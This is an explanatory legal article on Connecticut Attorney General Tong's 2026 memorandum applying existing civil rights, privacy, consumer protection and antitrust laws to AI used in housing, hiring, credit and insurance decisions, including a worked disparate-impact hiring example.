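# The Connecticut attorney general's 2026 memorandum on how existing state laws apply to AI

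## What the memorandum is and what legal force it has

On February 25, 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong issued an 11-page memorandum on how laws already in force in the state apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Connecticut had no general AI statute at the time. Tong's main claim was that a business using software to pick tenants, screen job applicants or decide on loans must obey the same civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust laws as a business whose staff make those choices without it. The memorandum explains how the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General (the Office), which investigates and sues on behalf of the state, interprets those laws, but it does not add to them.

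The memorandum is addressed to "State Officials, Agencies and Concerned Parties", according to Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026), a summary by lawyers at the firm Squire Patton Boggs. "Concerned Parties" could include almost anyone. In the passages that appear in the Connecticut Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Tong mainly has in mind consumers, who may not know what rights they have, and businesses that already use AI for tenant screening, hiring, credit and loan decisions, insurance claims and targeted advertising. His opening example of harm, however, is the spread of nonconsensual sexual images on Grok, xAI's AI platform.

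Grok generates pictures and text on request, but the programs that landlords and lenders use are mostly automated decision systems, which take in facts about a person and return a score, ranking, recommendation or decision. Some of these systems use machine learning to derive their rules from past data, and others apply a formula that a person wrote. Nearly all the business uses on Tong's list involve automated decision systems.

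### The four bodies of law and some terms

In *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026), the Connecticut Business and Industry Association, which represents the state's employers, summarized the memorandum as meaning that using AI exempts nobody from existing law. Attorney General Tong applies this point to four bodies of law.

Civil rights laws forbid discrimination based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, in areas including housing, employment, credit, insurance and health care. A refusal that would be illegal from a loan officer is also illegal when a program makes it.

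The main privacy law is the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA), in force since July 2023, which gives residents rights over their personal data. Separate statutes require businesses to keep personal information secure and to notify people after a breach.

The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA) is the state's general ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct. Tong's examples of violations include using AI to misrepresent a product's qualities and creating false reviews, according to Orrick's *Connecticut attorney general releases guidance on application of state and federal laws* (2026).

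Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up a market. They may not do it through a shared algorithm either.

The law firm Hunton's *Connecticut AG Clarifies AI Compliance Obligations Under CTDPA* lists the data security statutes separately and leaves out antitrust, but the Office's own press release lists the four parts above.

The company that makes an automated decision system is often not the one that uses it on people. A firm that builds tenant-screening software is the developer, and a landlord who screens applicants with it is the deployer. Both terms appear in Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2025, which failed. Under the bill, a developer of a "high-risk" system would have had to give deployers a description of its intended uses, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2025). Civil rights statutes predate these terms, and how far they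 apply to a developer, which never deals with the applicant, is a separate question.

Discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means harm that falls more heavily on a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face and lacks adequate justification. If a landlord's program takes points off for an applicant's race, that is disparate treatment. If the program has no data on race but takes points off for any past eviction filing, and such filings fall mostly on Black tenants, the result is disparate impact unless the landlord can justify the rule. The distinction matters for software because a program has no motive for a court to examine, and the people who installed it may not have meant to discriminate.

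### What the Office can do

Connecticut's voters elect the attorney general, whom the office's website calls the state's "chief civil legal officer". The attorney general gives state agencies legal advice, defends them in court, and brings cases on behalf of the public.

The Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *What is the difference between the Division of Criminal Justice and the Attorney General* explains that the Division prosecutes crimes and that the attorney general, with few exceptions, has no authority to do so. Consistent with that limit, the memorandum covers no criminal statutes, although Tong notes in it that they may still matter to people who use AI, according to *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The omission is still odd given the Grok example that opens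 the memorandum. Connecticut had recently made it a crime to distribute AI-generated pornographic images without the consent of the people they depict, in a law that took effect on October 1, as Inside Investigator reported. Prosecutors therefore have the most direct remedy for some of the conduct in that example.

On the civil side, the Office's broadest tool for discrimination cases is fairly new. Since July 2021, section 3-129g of the state's general statutes has allowed the attorney general to act against anyone whose "practice or pattern of conduct" deprives people of rights under state or federal law. The text, in the Connecticut General Assembly's chapter on the attorney general, allows a case to go through these stages:

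1. The Office investigates. It can issue subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or testify, and interrogatories, which are written questions. Prosecutors cannot use what it learns this way in a criminal case.
2. It may settle. The business gives an "assurance of discontinuance", a promise to stop the practice. If the business breaks the promise, the breach counts as prima facie proof that it violated the law, which means proof enough unless the business can rebut it.
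3. Otherwise the Office may sue, asking for an order to stop the practice and for damages. If the state wins damages, the court must direct them to the person who suffered the injury.
4. Where a defendant has interfered with a constitutional right, the court may add a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. For that the Office needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually demand.

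The wording suits automated decisions well because a program that applies the same rule to every applicant looks much more like a pattern than a landlord's single refusal, which may not amount to one.

The Office cannot sue under section 3-129g while the same dispute is pending before the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities (CHRO), the agency that receives individual discrimination complaints. It also cannot use the section against a state agency, or against state employees in their official capacity. The memorandum lists state officials and agencies first among its addressees, and the Office is their legal counsel. If an agency's own software discriminates, Tong can advise the agency to stop but cannot take it to court under section 3-129g.

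Under CUTPA, the state's commissioner of consumer protection can investigate and can ask the attorney general to seek an injunction or restitution, as Justia's *Section 42-110m* (2023) sets out. The penalty is up to $5,000 per violation, according to Privacy World. CUTPA also contains a private right of action, so anyone who has lost a measurable amount of money or property through an unfair or deceptive act can sue without waiting for the government.

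A violation of the CTDPA counts as an unfair trade practice, but the legislature barred private suits for these violations and left enforcement "solely" to the attorney general (FindLaw, *§ 42-525. Enforcement by Attorney General*). A resident whose data a business has misused under that act therefore depends on the Office to take up the matter. The resident can file a complaint on the Office's website, as Tong's press release invites consumers and businesses to do if they believe that unlawful AI use has harmed them. A complaint does not start a lawsuit, but it gives the Office a reason to look into the matter and decide whether to go further.

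### Why the memorandum binds nobody

None of these powers includes making law. Tong acknowledged in the memorandum that it is "neither binding nor precedential", a phrase that lawyers at Sheppard Mullin quote in the National Law Review. Three other kinds of document have more legal force.

The closest comparable document is the attorney general's formal opinion. Under section 3-125, either house of the legislature, certain legislative leaders, or the head of an executive department, board or commission may ask the attorney general for an opinion on a question of law. Formal opinions are numbered and name the official who asked. A 2011 opinion in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Formal Opinions*, addressed to Leo Arnone, deals with whether an administrative directive signed that September was binding. Formal opinions do not bind courts, but the notes to section 3-125 record a ruling that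 courts should consider them carefully and generally regard them as "highly persuasive". Tong's memorandum is addressed to everyone and does not answer a particular official's question. Because it disclaims any value as precedent, it seems intended to receive less deference than a formal opinion would.

Regulations carry more legal weight because they "have the force and effect of law", according to the Connecticut Legislative Commissioners' Office's *Regulations Drafting Manual* (2015). An agency can adopt one only if a statute authorizes it to. The draft then goes before the legislature's regulation review committee, according to the manual's 2024 edition, and the agency cannot enforce the regulation until the public can inspect it and the state has posted it online.

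Connecticut courts have enforced this distinction. The notes to the Connecticut General Assembly's published version of the administrative procedure act describe a welfare department whose "policy" required recipients to get approval before incurring moving expenses. The court held that the policy was a regulation, and that the department could not enforce it because it had skipped the required steps. An ordinary agency that issued a document like Tong's and then treated it as a set of rules would run the same risk. The act's definition of "agency" excludes the attorney general, so its procedures do not apply to the memorandum, but that exemption does not make the memorandum a regulation. Under the statute in Justia's *Section 42-110b* (2023), the commissioner of consumer protection, not the attorney general, has the power to define unfair practices under CUTPA by regulation. Tong's list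 of AI practices that may violate CUTPA is therefore only a list of examples.

A statute outranks all of these. Both houses of the legislature pass it, normally with the governor's signature, and courts must apply it unless it conflicts with a constitution or federal law. The Office can therefore accuse a business of violating CUTPA or the civil rights statutes, but not of violating the memorandum. A judge can reject Tong's reading of a statute if it is too broad.

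The memorandum still has practical weight, because its author helps decide whom the state investigates. *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026), written by the law firm Buchalter for its business readers, treats the document as a roadmap for complaints the Office might file, which would allege discrimination or deception, with AI as a background fact. That reading seems right as a guide to how the Office thinks, but weaker as a forecast of actual cases. The past enforcement that Tong cites, as Privacy World lists it, concerns design features that addict children and teenagers, and monopolies in internet search, smartphones and live-event ticketing, rather than programs that turned down tenants or borrowers.

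### The setting in February 2026, and earlier advisories

Broad AI bills had failed in Connecticut in each of the two previous years, as Senate Democrats and Governor Ned Lamont's administration disagreed over how strict the rules should be. The Daily Campus' *CT Attorney General Issues Warning* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on reporting by the news site CT Mirror. On the day the memorandum appeared, Bordonaro's *AG Tong issues legal guidance on how Connecticut laws apply to AI* (2026) reported that Lamont had urged caution about new rules but had also proposed a narrower bill for the 2026 session. The state enacted an AI law, Public Act 26-15, three months after the memorandum.

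The Trump administration had withdrawn earlier federal guidance on AI, but Tong pointed out in the memorandum that the federal antidiscrimination statutes behind that guidance were still in force.

Tong allowed that legislation could add to existing law. He wrote in the conclusion that the memorandum "focuses on the past and present, as it must", and he mentioned further protections for families "through legislative action". The same passage describes the Office's existing powers as "the most effective tools available", but the text of the statutes cannot prove how well those powers work.

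Other attorneys general had already published similar advisories. Sheppard Mullin's *Connecticut's AI Advisory* (2026) places Tong's in a trend that includes Oregon's in December 2024 and New Jersey's in January 2025. Massachusetts and California are also part of that trend. Massachusetts had no general consumer privacy act, and its April 2024 advisory relied mostly on the state's consumer protection statute. Oregon's attorney general wrote for companies and could draw on a general privacy act, much as Tong later did. New Jersey's guidance covers only discrimination, under a single state statute. California's attorney general issued two advisories at once, one for businesses and consumers in general and one on health care.

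## The attorney general's case on discrimination in housing, jobs, credit and insurance

Tong argues that a landlord who rejects an applicant on a program's recommendation is still responsible for the decision, which is illegal if the reason is race, age or another protected characteristic. Sheppard Mullin notes that the memorandum applies the same reasoning to education and public accommodations (businesses that serve the general public).

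The wording of the statutes supports Tong. Connecticut's employment section covers a refusal to hire by an employer "or the employer's agent", and its housing section covers any act that would "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a dwelling. Neither is limited to decisions that people make unaided. The Connecticut Supreme Court has also ruled that good faith does not excuse an employer, because the statute targets "the effect, not the purpose, of discrimination", according to the case notes that the Connecticut General Assembly publishes with the state's human rights chapter. An employer therefore cannot rely on a sincere belief that a program was neutral. Since October 2026, Connecticut has also barred employers from offering an automated tool as a defense to a discrimination complaint, according to lawsnap, in *Connecticut Just Barred the “Algorithm Did It” Defense*.

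The same sections forbid refusing people "because of" their race or sex, so proving discrimination requires showing that connection as well as responsibility. Unless race or sex is one of a program's inputs, the applicant will usually need to argue disparate impact, and the legal basis for that argument in Connecticut is much stronger for jobs than for loans.

### The statutes for each kind of decision

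| Decision | Main Connecticut law | Main federal law | How a rejected applicant starts a state claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | § 46a-64c | Fair Housing Act | CHRO complaint, or a lawsuit within one year |
| Jobs | § 46a-60 | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, Americans with Disabilities Act, Age Discrimination in Employment Act | CHRO complaint, with a lawsuit only after the CHRO releases the case |
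| Credit | § 46a-66 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CHRO complaint or a lawsuit within one year, but not both |
| Insurance | Insurance statutes | No general statute | Usually a complaint to the state Insurance Department |

**Housing.** The federal Fair Housing Act bans discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status, which mostly means having children at home. Connecticut adds age, marital status, lawful source of income, veteran status and being a victim of domestic violence, among others. A separate section of state law covers sexual orientation. The state act exempts some small owner-occupied buildings.

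Source of income is the added protection that tenant-screening software is most likely to violate. It covers housing assistance such as Section 8 vouchers, through which the federal government pays part of a tenant's rent. The Connecticut Supreme Court has ruled that landlords may not turn tenants away merely for having vouchers, or set stricter income requirements for them than for other applicants. Landlords may still reject someone whose income is too low for reasons unrelated to the voucher. A program that compares a voucher holder's wages with the full rent, ignoring the part the government pays, could therefore get its user into legal trouble.

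Housing advertisements come under a stricter rule. The same court held that a statement about a dwelling is illegal, even without a discriminatory motive, if a reasonable listener would take it to express a preference or limitation based on a protected characteristic. If a leasing chatbot told a caller that the building does not take vouchers, nobody would have to establish why the chatbot said it.

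Title VII bars job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. Title VII and the disability act apply to employers with at least 15 employees, and the age act to those with at least 20. Connecticut's statute applies to employers with as few as one employee. The traits it protects include marital status, ancestry and status as a victim of domestic violence, and other provisions cover genetic information and sexual orientation.

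Two Connecticut rules apply directly to automated hiring. An employer generally may not ask for a birth date or graduation date on an initial application, so an online form that collects those dates for a screening program can be illegal regardless of how the program uses them. Connecticut's Supreme Court also ruled against an employer that excluded an applicant from a position without defining the job's requirements or testing what the applicant could do. A filter that rejects every résumé with a certain feature creates the same legal risk if that feature is associated with a disability.

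The employment statute may also apply to developers. It forbids any person, "whether an employer or an employee or not", to aid or abet a discriminatory employment practice. The Connecticut Supreme Court applied an earlier version of this rule to a newspaper that had sorted its help-wanted advertisements by sex. A developer that offered employers a setting to screen out women would be in a similar position. It is harder to say that a developer aids discrimination when neither it nor its customer knew the program had a discriminatory effect.

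**Credit.** Connecticut bars lenders from discriminating based on sex, age, race, religious creed, national origin, marital status, physical disability and several other characteristics. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists fewer characteristics, but it includes income from public assistance, which the state's credit section does not mention.

A rejected borrower who sues under the state section can recover actual losses and up to $1,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, total punitive damages are capped at $5,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a faulty model illegally refused 1,000 people, each would receive at most $5 in punitive damages. The more generous federal act caps them at $500,000 or 1 percent of net worth, whichever is less, for a class and allows five years to sue.

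### What the Office can sue over, and how a CHRO complaint differs

Section 3-129g, the attorney general's civil rights power, contains no list of protected characteristics and creates no new rights. It gives the Office a way to enforce rights that other laws have created. Under the text in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 35 Attorney General* (2026), the Office can sue over a "practice or pattern of conduct" of either of two kinds:

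- conduct that "subjects, or causes to be subjected" other people to the loss of rights under state or federal law;
- conduct that interferes with those rights through threats, intimidation or coercion.

Cases about automated decisions would normally fall under the first. The Office could use the words "causes to be subjected" to argue that a developer is responsible when its program leads landlords or employers to discriminate, although the developer could answer that its customers made the decisions.

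According to Privacy World, Tong maintains that because the section mentions the laws of the United States, the Office can also use it to enforce the federal antidiscrimination statutes. That is a natural reading, but a defendant might object that Congress decided who may enforce each federal statute. In most cases the Office could avoid the dispute by relying on Connecticut law, which usually covers the same conduct.

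Under *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 46a-82*, anyone who claims to have suffered from a discriminatory practice can file a written complaint with the CHRO under oath, without having to show that anyone else received the same treatment. If the case goes to a hearing and the complainant wins, the hearing officer can order the business to stop and, depending on the kind of case, award damages and attorney's fees. The Connecticut Supreme Court has confirmed that the CHRO may also find violations of Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act under a state section on the deprivation of rights. The CHRO can also hear complaints against state agencies, which the attorney general's office cannot sue under section 3-129g.

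Individuals can more easily go to the CHRO, but the Office has an important advantage in cases about automated decisions because it can subpoena the results for everyone the program assessed and compare groups, while a rejected applicant sees only their own result. The bar on suing while a dispute is before the CHRO applies only to a case with "the same parties" and the same alleged facts. One tenant's complaint therefore would not obviously block a state lawsuit about hundreds of other tenants, though a landlord would probably argue that it did.

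The Office's remedies are strongest in housing. Since January 1, 2026, it has been able to ask a court for remedies previously available to the CHRO. The analysis of an earlier bill with nearly identical wording, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Legal Proceedings Involving Housing Matters and the Impermissible Use* (2025), lists them. They include an order keeping a home off the market while the case is pending, up to $50,000 in punitive damages for the victim, and a civil penalty for the state of up to $10,000 for a first violation and up to $50,000 for repeated ones. The Office can seek these remedies for a pattern of conduct or for a potential violation uncovered by one of its investigations.

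No such addition exists for jobs or credit. In those cases the Office can ask for damages and an order to stop the conduct, but it will seldom obtain the civil penalty in section 3-129g, because that penalty applies only to interference with constitutional rights, and most of those rights restrain the government rather than private employers or lenders.

### Proving disparate treatment

If a program takes race or sex into account and lowers a person's score for it, the program's own rules are direct evidence of disparate treatment. Without evidence like that, courts use a method that the US Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) and that Connecticut's courts follow. The burden shifts between the two sides:

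1. The applicant shows that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and were rejected in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The court then presumes that the employer discriminated.
2. The employer can remove the presumption by giving a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant must then persuade the court, on the balance of the evidence, that the stated reason was a pretext.

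An employer that uses software can easily meet the second step by answering that the applicant scored 61 and the cutoff was 70. Connecticut's Supreme Court has accepted a reason of this general type, ruling for an employer that denied a promotion to someone who lacked a license that earlier holders of the job had needed. The applicant might win at the third step by showing that staff waived the cutoff for others, or that someone chose an input such as zip code to screen by race.

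Two Connecticut Appellate Court rulings help applicants. In one, the court held that a company can be liable for an unbiased official's decision if the information behind it came through a biased employee. A program that ranks staff partly on a prejudiced supervisor's ratings seems a close parallel. In the other, the court held that under state law a protected characteristic need only have been a motivating factor in the decision. The federal age discrimination act sets a higher standard, requiring a worker to prove that the employer would have acted differently but for the worker's age.

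These rules still depend on finding a biased person somewhere in the process, but many programs produce unequal results without one. For example, a program trained on a company's past hiring may learn to prefer traits that happened to be common among the people hired.

### Disparate impact and its basis in Connecticut law

To prove disparate impact under Title VII, the applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

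Title VII also lets an applicant challenge a decision process as a whole when its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A person turned down by a machine learning model with thousands of internal settings would not have to identify which setting was responsible.

Connecticut's main sections on jobs, housing and credit contain no express rule on disparate impact, so the authority for it must come from the courts or federal law.

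The case is strongest for employment. The Connecticut Supreme Court's statement about "the effect, not the purpose" supports it, and the Appellate Court has said that the legislature meant state discrimination law to have the same scope as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The US Supreme Court recognized disparate impact under that act in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991.

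The argument that Connecticut's housing law covers disparate impact relies on wording it shares with the federal Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the federal act covers disparate impact, relying partly on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". Connecticut's housing section contains the same phrase, and the state's courts look to federal decisions when a state civil rights law has a federal counterpart, though they have sometimes given residents more protection than federal law does. Attorney General Tong has favored this approach since at least 2021, when he joined a coalition of 23 states that asked the US Department of Housing and Urban Development to restore its disparate impact rule, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Supports Housing Protections Against Discrimination* (2021).

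The case on credit is the weakest of the three. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. The theory rested largely on Regulation B, which implements the act, and its official commentary, and the Trump administration set out to remove the theory in 2025. That matters because Connecticut's credit section protects lenders from liability for anything done "in conformity with" a regulation from an agency with authority under the federal act. A lender could argue that a model that satisfies a narrower Regulation B is also protected under state law. The Office could reply that a regulation that merely stops forbidding a practice does not require it. The Office's reading seems to fit the word "conformity" better, but the Office would have to win that argument before it could address the model itself.

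### A hiring example

Suppose an employer uses a program to screen résumés for a warehouse job, and 200 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The program passes 120 people (60 percent) from group A and 72 (36 percent) from group B.

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such cases in 1978. If one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate, they generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. Here the rates are 36 percent and 60 percent, a ratio of 0.6. To reach four-fifths, the program would have had to pass 48 percent of group B, or 96 people instead of 72.

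The rule of thumb ignores the size of the groups, so courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference. With 200 people in each group, the gap is about 4.8 standard deviations, and courts begin to give weight to a gap at two or three. If each group had only 25 people, and 15 passed in one and 9 in the other, the percentages and the ratio of 0.6 would be the same, but the gap would be about 1.7 standard deviations. A small employer's records may therefore prove little, even if it uses the same program as a large employer.

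The employer might answer that it interviewed extra people from group B and hired equally from both groups. The US Supreme Court rejected that defense in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the state was the employer. About 54 percent of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with about 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held that a fair overall result did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects each person the test excluded. The same reasoning applies to a résumé screener at the start of a hiring process.

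Now suppose that most of the gap comes from one rule that takes off points for any break in employment longer than six months. The employer has to show that the rule is related to the job. Evidence that past workers with such breaks performed worse in the warehouse would help. Evidence from the developer that the program predicts which applicants managers used to choose would not be enough, since the managers may have had the same bias.

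If the employer justifies the rule, the applicants can propose a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose that without the rule the program passes 116 people from group A and 100 from group B, and that the people it selects do the job just as well. The pass rates are then 58 and 50 percent, a ratio of 0.86. An employer that refused to make this change would probably lose, even though its original rule had some value. If the groups differ by race or sex, however, Title VII forbids the employer from lowering the passing score for group B alone.

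The result also depends on which trait separates the groups. If group B consists of applicants over 40, federal law lets the employer defend the rule as based on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than business necessity, and the employer does not have to adopt a better alternative. The Americans with Disabilities Act also forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out a single disabled person, unless they are job-related and necessary. An applicant who took a career break for cancer treatment might therefore have a claim without statistics.

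### A lender's duty to give reasons

Unlike an employer or landlord, a lender must tell applicants why it refused them. The memorandum notes that this duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies when a lender uses an algorithmic model, according to Sheppard's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI*.

Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be ones that affected the decision, so a lender cannot cite "insufficient income" if income made no difference.

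With an old-fashioned scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a denial by simple arithmetic. Suppose the lender requires 640 points and an applicant gets 600. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost 35 points for high card balances and 15 for a short credit history, and gained 10 for income. The lender should report the high balances and the short history as its reasons.

A machine learning model has no such table of points. The lender has to estimate how much each input mattered, for example by replacing the applicant's card balance with a typical one and running the model again. When inputs affect one another, two reasonable methods can rank the reasons differently. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. That duty comes from the statute and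 the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

Connecticut's credit section has no notice requirement of its own, so the Office would have to rely on its power to enforce federal rights to act against a lender that gives vague reasons. Under the federal act, applicants are "entitled" to a statement of reasons, which fits the language of section 3-129g well.

An accurate reason for refusing credit does not prove that the lender's model is fair. The lender may have refused someone for a short credit history, a factor that counts mostly against recent immigrants. The applicant can at least learn from the notice what to challenge. The antidiscrimination statutes do not require landlords or employers to give similar notice. If they act on a screening company's report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to identify the company but not to explain their decision.

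### Why insurance is harder

The memorandum lists insurance among the areas where discrimination law applies to algorithms, but the general argument fits insurance less neatly than housing, jobs and credit. Insurers are supposed to treat people differently according to risk. If one group of drivers costs an insurer $1,200 a year in claims and another costs $800, charging both groups the same price would make the safer drivers pay part of the others' claims.

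Connecticut's insurance statutes forbid rates that are "unfairly discriminatory", which in insurance law mainly means charging different prices for the same risk. A disparate impact claim instead concerns whether a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Suppose an insurer charges more to drivers with poor credit histories, and Black drivers are more likely to have such histories. If credit history predicts claims, the insurer has a strong answer to a charge of unfair discrimination, even though the higher prices fall more heavily on Black customers.

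Some distinctions between customers are illegal even if they predict insurance claims well. A Connecticut auto insurer may not turn down a driver because of race, religion, nationality or ethnicity. It may consider where the car is kept only if it has a business purpose that is not a pretext for unfair discrimination. An AI model makes such rules harder to apply because it can combine dozens of facts that look harmless but together reveal a lot about a person's race.

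The Office also has less direct authority over insurance. The human rights chapter has sections on jobs, housing and credit but none on insurance, and the state's insurance commissioner is the main regulator. The Office could argue that an insurer is a public accommodation, or that a discriminatory price violates a right for the purposes of section 3-129g, but both arguments are less certain than a case against a landlord. Federal law is of limited help because Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945. The Americans with Disabilities Act makes an exception for underwriting that is based on risk and consistent with state law.

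The most detailed Connecticut guidance on AI in insurance is the state Insurance Department's Bulletin MC-25, issued in February 2024. It follows a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators. The bulletin tells insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the ban on unfair discrimination. The Department expects each insurer to have a written program for managing its AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, and check the systems and data it buys. The Department can ask for related records during an examination, and insurers based in Connecticut must certify their compliance every year.

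The bulletin is more specific than Tong's memorandum about what a business should do, but it sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule and does not change the legal meaning of unfair discrimination. An insurer could follow all the recommended procedures and still use a factor that burdens one racial group, as long as the factor reflects risk and no statute forbids it.

### Duties that the memorandum does not create

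Some commercial summaries make the memorandum sound much more demanding than it is. Captain Compliance's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2026) says companies using AI for hiring, credit, insurance and similar decisions "must conduct bias testing", audit the results for disparate impact and keep documents that support their criteria. Captain Compliance sells compliance software and offers it at the end of the article.

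The law firms Sheppard and Orrick mention no such duties in their accounts of the civil rights part. Buchalter recommends that companies review their data and its "downstream effects", but this is the firm's own advice. The main Connecticut sections on jobs, housing and credit forbid discriminatory decisions but do not require anyone to audit a program. Insurers have separate duties to assess risks under the Insurance Department's bulletin, as do some businesses under the CTDPA.

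The advice to test is still sensible, because an employer accused of disparate impact has to justify its own practice. Testing also carries a risk, since the Office can subpoena the results, and an employer that found a large disparity and did nothing would look worse than one that never checked. The warehouse employer in the example could have compared the two groups before relying on the screener, and would have found the ratio of 0.6 in time to drop the rule about career breaks. Skipping that comparison would not itself violate a civil rights statute, but the employer would still have to justify the program's 128 rejections in group B.

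## The attorney general's case on personal data used to train and run AI

The Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA) applies to the personal data that a business collects, uses to train a model and feeds into it, while discrimination statutes apply later, to the decision the program produces. In *Old Dog, New Tricks*, written for clients of the law firm Paul Hastings, Charfoos and Reed (2026) summarize Tong's view that a business must be able to honor people's rights over their data even after the data have gone into an AI system.

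Most of the act's duties fall on the controller, the business that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and must follow the controller's instructions. The act gives rights to "consumers", meaning Connecticut residents who are not acting as workers or business owners. Few of the act's rules mention AI, but they cover any operation on personal data, "whether by manual or automated means", including training a model on customer records.

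Tong wrote while the law was changing. Governor Lamont had signed major amendments on June 25, 2025, as BCLP's *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law* (2025) reports, but most of the privacy changes did not take effect until July 1, 2026. A smaller set followed on October 1, according to WilmerHale's *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections* (2026). The table shows the main July 1 changes, taken from the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025).

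| Subject | Before July 1, 2026 | Since July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Data on at least 100,000 residents a year, or on 25,000 if data sales brought in over 25 percent of revenue | Data on at least 35,000 residents a year, or any sensitive data, or any offer of personal data for sale |
| Training large language models | No specific disclosure | The privacy notice must state whether the business collects, uses or sells personal data for this purpose |
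| Retroactive changes in data practices | No specific rule | Notice to the people affected and a chance to withdraw consent |
| Opting out of profiling | Only for "solely" automated decisions | For any automated decision with a significant effect |
| After an automated decision | No specific rights | If feasible, rights to question the result, learn the reason and review the data; for housing, also correction and a new evaluation |

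The new size thresholds reach much further than the drop from 100,000 to 35,000 people suggests. Handling sensitive data brings a business under the law however few people are involved, unless the data are used only to complete a payment. Sensitive data now include Social Security numbers, so a landlord with six apartments who collects them from applicants seems to be covered. The test for selling data is also broad, because a "sale" can be an exchange for something other than money. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* points out that the law may therefore cover many small businesses that do targeted advertising.

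The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), a public notice issued in September, tells residents that the CTDPA has "specific revenue thresholds", but the legislature had removed the law's only revenue test as of July 1.

### Collecting data and training a model

A controller's privacy notice must list the kinds of personal data it processes and its purposes for doing so. The new statement about large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, only has to disclose whether the controller collects, uses or sells personal data to train them. The controller does not have to name the model or describe the data. The act does not define "large language model", and a company that trains an ordinary tenant-scoring model could truthfully answer no. Residents can opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some profiling,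 but they have no specific right to opt out of training.

The act also requires data minimization, which means collecting no more than a purpose calls for. In February, according to Charfoos and Reed, Tong described the standard as collecting only data that are adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary. Since July, collection must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes disclosed to the consumer. Under both standards the company chooses the purposes, so a company that discloses that it trains models to predict late rent can justify collecting much more than one that promises only to check an applicant's income.

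The limit on new purposes is stricter. Suppose a property manager collected pay stubs in 2024 to check whether applicants could afford the rent, and now wants to use them to train a model that predicts late payment. If the new use is neither reasonably necessary to the old purpose nor compatible with it, the manager needs each applicant's consent. The act lists five factors: what people reasonably expected when they handed over the data, how the two purposes are related, how the new use might affect people, the manager's relationship with them when it collected the data, and any added safeguards such as encryption. The applicants probably expected a single check of their own finances, so the Office would have a good argument that training requires consent. That argument became slightly stronger in October, when the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) removed "material"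 from "material new purpose".

Tong also gave AI training as an example of a retroactive change. According to Privacy World, he advised that a business making such a change must notify consumers and let them withdraw consent they had already given. The statute supports this but is awkwardly worded. The duty to notify refers to data the business will collect after the change, while the chance to withdraw consent concerns data it already has. It is also unclear what people can withdraw if the business never needed their consent. If the new purpose is incompatible with the old one, notice and a chance to withdraw are not enough, because the business needs consent before it starts.

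Businesses generally may not process sensitive data with AI unless the consumer first consents, as Tong says. Orrick lists some of the categories in the memorandum: children's data, precise location, religion, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and citizenship status. Health and biometric data also count. Since July, the law has also required the processing to be reasonably necessary for its purpose.

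The biggest difficulty for Tong's argument about training is an exception that the memorandum's summaries do not discuss. The act does not restrict controllers from using or keeping data internally to "conduct internal research to develop, improve or repair products, services or technology". A screening company could argue that training its next model is such research. The Office could reply that a model sold to hundreds of landlords is a product, not internal research, and that reading the exception so broadly would leave little of the rule on new purposes. Both readings fit the text, but the act would require the company, as the controller, to prove that the exception applies.

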